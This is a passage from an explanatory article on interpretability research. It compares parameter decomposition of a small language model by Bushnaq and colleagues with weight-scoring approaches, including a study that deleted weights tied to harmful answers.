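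The random deletions in the 2025 version can miss harmful combinations of pieces, so the 2026 method searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and could describe the role of many of the pieces. Some computations in the attention layers were spread over several heads. One pair of pieces, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited pieces by hand to change part of how the model predicts emotions, and they correctly predicted the results beforehand. That is better evidence than an edit that merely succeeds.

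The method still uses gradients to help map how the pieces influence one another. Its main drawback is scale, because decomposition has to train the pieces for each model, whereas scoring weights takes only backward passes. The largest model in the study of harmful answers has almost 500 times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The right unit may also depend on the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe single weights far more often in a model whose training forced most weights to zero than in an ordinary one.

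None of these studies has applied both approaches to the same behaviour in the same model. It isn't known whether the 1,000 weights that Shapira and colleagues deleted belong to a few parts of the model with clear roles or to many unrelated parts.
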